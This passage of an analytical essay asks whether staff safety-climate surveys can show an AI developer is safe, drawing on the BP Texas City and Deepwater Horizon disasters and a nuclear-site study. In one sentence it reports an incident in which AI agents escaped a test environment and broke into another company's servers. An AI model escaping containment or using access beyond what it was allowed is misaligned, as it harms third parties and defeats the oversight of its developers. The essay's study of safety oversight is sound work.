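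It could also ask about the competition between safety and other goals directly. The following three items are only illustrations and come from no existing questionnaire. Staff would rate each on the usual five-point scale:

- "Top management delays a release when safety evaluations are unfinished."
- "My direct manager accepts a missed deadline when we need the time to investigate unsafe behaviour in a model."
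- "People who hold up a release by finding a serious safety problem do as well in promotions as people who ship on time."

The first two items separate top management from the direct manager, as Zohar and Luria did. The third adapts one of Zohar's original dimensions, the effect of safe conduct on promotion. All three describe things staff could have seen for themselves, so a company or an outside assessor could compare the answers with release dates and promotion records.

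Each item should also have the option "I have not seen this situation", because only a few people at an AI developer may know whether the evaluations were finished before a launch. Suppose that 20 of 100 employees worked on the last few releases and rate the first item 2, while the other 80 know only the chief executive's speeches and rate it 4. The average is 3.6, which looks acceptable, and the agreement index r_wg is 0.68, just below the usual threshold of 0.70. If the 80 chose the new option instead, the average would cover only the 20 who worked on the releases, and it would be 2.

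## Whether a survey could show that an AI developer is safe

Suppose an AI developer published a climate score of 4.4 out of 5 and argued that it was therefore unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For that conclusion to follow from the score, five things would have to be true:

1. Staff can see the dangers that matter.
2. They answer candidly.
3. They all mean the same thing by "safety".
4. Companies with good scores have fewer disasters, as well as fewer everyday accidents.
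5. The score stays accurate once regulators or the public rely on it.

### What staff can see

A press operator can see a missing guard and knows roughly what the press could do to his hand. Hazards at an AI developer are harder to see. A model may behave dangerously only in situations that nobody has tested, and many employees don't work on the model but in areas such as data centres or sales. If employees all wrongly believe that the model is harmless, they will give similar answers, and the r_wg index of agreement will be high.

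The crew of the Deepwater Horizon may have shared a mistake of this kind. Transocean owned this drilling rig and was using it to drill the Macondo well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico when the well blew out on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. Reviewers had surveyed the crew a few weeks earlier, and *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011) quotes the reviewers' warning that Transocean's crews "don't always know what they don't know". The crew felt good about safety on the rig. But they judged it by the number of injuries that kept someone off work, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), and that number is a poor guide to the risk of a blowout.

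Staff can answer climate questions without assessing the hazard themselves. An engineer who can't judge a safety evaluation may still know whether managers waited for it to finish. However, managers could wait for every evaluation and still release a dangerous model because the evaluations missed the danger. A high score therefore shows at most that managers take the known dangers seriously.

### Whether they answer candidly

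Employees who see a problem may not admit it in a survey. Many own shares in their company, and those shares could lose value if the company published bad results. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the most sought-after researchers have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In a small team, a manager may also be able to guess who gave a low rating.

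In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) describes a letter in which the three said they feared that communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

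Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. For a survey, though, the remaining staff's beliefs matter most. Employees who think OpenAI fired the three for dissent may give cautious answers to any questionnaire from the company, even if they are wrong about the reason.

Departures also change who answers the survey. Suppose eight members of a ten-person team rate management 4 and the other two rate it 1, for an average of 3.4. If the two critics leave, the average rises to 4.0 even though management has done nothing differently.

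Some AI researchers are outspoken, however. Curi reports that more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a petition on "pacing the frontier". When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly criticised its safety practices, several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns. People who speak out under their own names would probably be frank in an anonymous survey. But elite researchers can speak freely partly because they are hard to replace, and contractors and junior engineers have less protection. *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), from the University of Manchester, reports interviews with engineers in technology, finance and other industries, many of whom knew which safeguards they wanted but felt unable to put them in place. The lead researcher said that raising concerns hurt the engineers professionally.

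The poll in which 82 per cent of "AI workers" had kept quiet about a concern can't establish how common silence is. Movchan Agency published it on its own blog, and the figure means little unless we know whom the agency asked and who declined. Suppose it invited 1,000 people, of whom 200 had kept quiet about a concern. If 82 of those 200 answered because the subject mattered to them, and only 18 of the other 800 answered, the result would be 82 per cent when the true share was 20 per cent. Mousicos also reports that 72 per cent of respondents would support a pause on AI capabilities. That view may be common in the industry, or worried people may have been more likely to respond.

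A company can reduce this problem by inviting all staff, or a random sample, to take the survey and reporting how many replied. ONR's *Safety culture assessment and improvement* (2025), a guide for British nuclear inspectors, treats a completion rate above 30 per cent as adequate when the whole workforce gets the survey. That seems low for an AI developer, because the 70 per cent who don't reply could include most of the people who are afraid to answer.

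### Which kind of safety

BP's *Sustainability Review 2009* stated that injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 per cent since 1999. In the same decade, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP had concentrated on preventing everyday injuries (personal safety) at the expense of preventing rare, large accidents such as explosions (process safety). Large accidents mostly have different causes from those that occupational safety programmes address, according to the National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012). A refinery worker could therefore have truthfully reported that managers were strict about helmets and handrails while the equipment around him was in dangerously poor condition.

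One employee at an AI developer may take "safety" to mean preventing harmful answers to users, another protecting the model from theft, and a third keeping AI systems under human control. If managers always delay a release over harmful answers but never over signs that a model evades control, most of the staff could still strongly agree with the survey statement "safety comes first here".

These goals can also conflict. OpenAI defended the three dismissals as protecting sensitive information, while the researchers saw their work with outsiders as part of making AI safe. Their colleagues might disagree about whether the firings show that the company takes safety seriously or that it doesn't.

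More precise wording would help. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) surveyed American nuclear workers with items such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". An AI developer could likewise ask separately about harmful outputs, security and loss of control. This would make the questionnaire longer, and only a few specialists may have seen enough to answer the items on loss of control.

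### Whether good scores go with fewer disasters

Safety climate scores modestly predict everyday injuries. Disasters are too rare to study in the same way, so the evidence linking them to safety climate comes from investigations of individual accidents and from research on less serious events.

In late 2004, the manager of BP's Texas City refinery had consultants from the Telos Group survey and interview workers there. According to the Chemical Safety Board's 2007 accident report, the consultants reported in January 2005 that workers had an exceptional fear of a catastrophic accident and believed that production and budgets came before safety. The refinery exploded on 23 March, which left little time to act on the findings. But BP had also set a target of cutting the budget by 25 per cent that year, even though much of the equipment was in disrepair.

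After the explosion, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, which surveyed workers at BP's American refineries and interviewed corporate managers. In 2007 the panel concluded that BP had emphasised personal safety over process safety and had not created a trusting and open environment. BP acted on these findings, and an independent expert monitoring its progress reported that the refineries had met nearly all their milestones for 2009, though much work remained. But the Chemical Safety Board found that the risk management system BP developed after Texas City had not benefited the Macondo well by 2010.

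Transocean's survey gave a much more reassuring picture than the one at Texas City. According to Energy Voice, Transocean ordered the review after four fatal incidents, and an outside firm, Lloyd's Register, carried it out. Reviewers visited the Deepwater Horizon from 12 to 16 March 2010, five weeks before the blowout. They judged the rig "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management and called its safety culture "robust". Almost everyone felt able to raise a safety concern and expected action if it could be dealt with on the rig.

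The same review contained several warnings. About 46 per cent of crew members surveyed thought that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, and 15 per cent said there were not always enough people to work safely. Staff felt they had little influence on decisions above the rig. *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety* (Urbina, 2010) reports that some workers blamed unreliable equipment on the company putting drilling ahead of planned maintenance. Zohar wanted to measure this sort of trade-off, and their complaint should have counted for more than the favourable overall verdict. The summary report is dated 2 July, ten weeks after the blowout and too late to help prevent it.

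These two cases show that a disaster can follow either a bad survey or a fairly good one, but we can't tell from them how often that happens, because investigators rarely write reports on refineries that had bad surveys and no explosion.

The study by Morrow and colleagues is better suited to that question. In the summer of 2010, they surveyed staff at 63 nuclear sites, 97 per cent of those operating in the United States. They invited about 100 randomly chosen people per site, of whom 48 per cent responded, and analysed 2,876 responses. They then compared each site's average with 11 performance measures for 2010 and again for 2011, including these six:

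| Measure | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Allegations made to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Degree of extra regulatory oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Rate of human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Rate of injury accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation, and a negative correlation means that sites with better scores had fewer problems. Of the 22 correlations with the overall score, 13 were significant. The injury rate was the only one of the 11 measures with no significant correlation in either year, which is further evidence that injuries are a poor guide to a plant's safety.

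This is probably the best evidence that survey scores are linked to process safety, but the links are modest. The correlation of −0.27 means that the 2010 scores accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in the next year's unplanned shutdowns. The four items on whether safety takes priority, which come closest to Zohar's concept, did not significantly predict shutdowns in either year. Morrow and colleagues stress that their results do not establish cause and effect, and that no threshold exists for a "healthy" culture. They did not track what the plants did with their scores. No site had a disaster, so the study can't show whether a high score makes one less likely.

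Testing AI developers in this way would be even harder. Researchers could count less serious events, such as the incident in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. But there are very few companies to compare, and with only ten, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, far stronger than any correlation in the nuclear study.

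Differences between companies may also be small. Judging by the published figures, only about 6 per cent of the variation in nuclear workers' overall scores was between sites, against about 72 per cent for the factories in Zohar's 1980 study. If AI developers resemble the nuclear sites, averaging the scores of 20 people from each company would give a reliability of about 0.54, compared with 0.98 for Zohar's factories, and a ranking based on those averages would be mostly useless.

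### When a good score becomes valuable

The nuclear scores came from a research survey with no pass mark. If a regulator required a score of 4.0 before each release, managers would have a strong reason to reach that score. They could remind their teams that a bad result would delay the launch and hurt the share price, survey people just after a bonus, or leave out contractors. Under Measure 8.3 of the EU code, the company makes most of these choices itself.

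During the litigation over the Macondo blowout, an expert commissioned by BP concluded that the company had "succeeded in creating a well elaborated safety culture", citing its policies and its efforts to learn from incidents. The Chemical Safety Board objected that she had not assessed whether BP followed its risk policies at Macondo. Her report was not a staff survey, and she may have been sincere, but a regulator would have learned little from it about the decisions that led to the blowout.

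Pressure to improve a score can also do some good, since managers may decide that the easiest way to get better ratings is to delay a launch when the evaluations are unfinished. But real improvement and coaching both raise the average, so a regulator would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as whether the company now postpones more releases. A regulator with that evidence should give the survey less weight.

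### A bad score as a warning

A company can still learn a lot from a bad score. Most of the problems above, including fear, coaching, share ownership and the departure of critics, push scores up. If staff rate managers badly despite these problems, the simplest explanation is that something is wrong.

A hypothetical example shows how a low score can be more informative than a high one. Suppose that half of all developers neglect safety. Suppose also that 90 per cent of the developers that take safety seriously get a high score, as do 60 per cent of those that neglect it, because their staff are afraid or can't see the problem. A high score then lowers the probability that a developer neglects safety only from 50 to 40 per cent, while a low score raises it to 80 per cent.

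The survey at Texas City was a warning of this kind. A less dramatic example comes from the US nuclear regulator, which checks whether nuclear workers can speak freely. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reports that numerous surveys of the regulator's own employees had found too many who were afraid of reprisals.

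A gap between groups can be as informative as a low average. If executives rate "top management delays a release when safety evaluations are unfinished" at 4.8 and the people who run the evaluations rate it at 2.5, either the executives don't know what happens or the evaluators don't know why managers decided as they did. A large enough fall over time can also be a warning. With 46 respondents per survey and answers as spread out as in the nuclear study, a fall of less than about a third of a point on the seven-point scale could easily be due to chance.

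Some low scores will be false warnings, because staff may be angry about pay or a company may have hired unusually critical people. A regulator should therefore respond to a low score with an investigation rather than a fine, which would also give managers less reason to coach staff on their answers.

An outside body should hold the raw survey answers so that managers never see them. It should report results only for groups that meet a minimum size, perhaps ten people, and check that nobody can work out an individual's answer by subtraction. For example, if a department of 11 averages 4.0 and a team of ten within it averages 4.3, the remaining person must have answered 1.

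Interviews can then help explain the scores. ONR considers a survey without qualitative work inadequate in most cases, and suggests that an experienced assessor may need about 16 individual interviews. It also warns against relying only on volunteers, because people who don't volunteer often hold views that assessors need to hear. ONR expects an independent assessment at least every ten years, which would be far too infrequent for AI developers that release several models a year.

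Finally, assessors should compare what people say with what the company has done. An outside firm ran Transocean's survey, interviewed staff and judged the Deepwater Horizon's culture robust. The year before, Britain's safety regulator had inspected four of the company's North Sea rigs and found a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance", according to SHP Online's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs*. The Deepwater Horizon's crew also believed that THINK, the company's procedure for planning risky work, was sound. After the Macondo blowout, the Chemical Safety Board found that the crew had not properly applied Transocean's planning and risk management processes. Comparing the procedure with the rig's actual work in March might have revealed some of the same failings.
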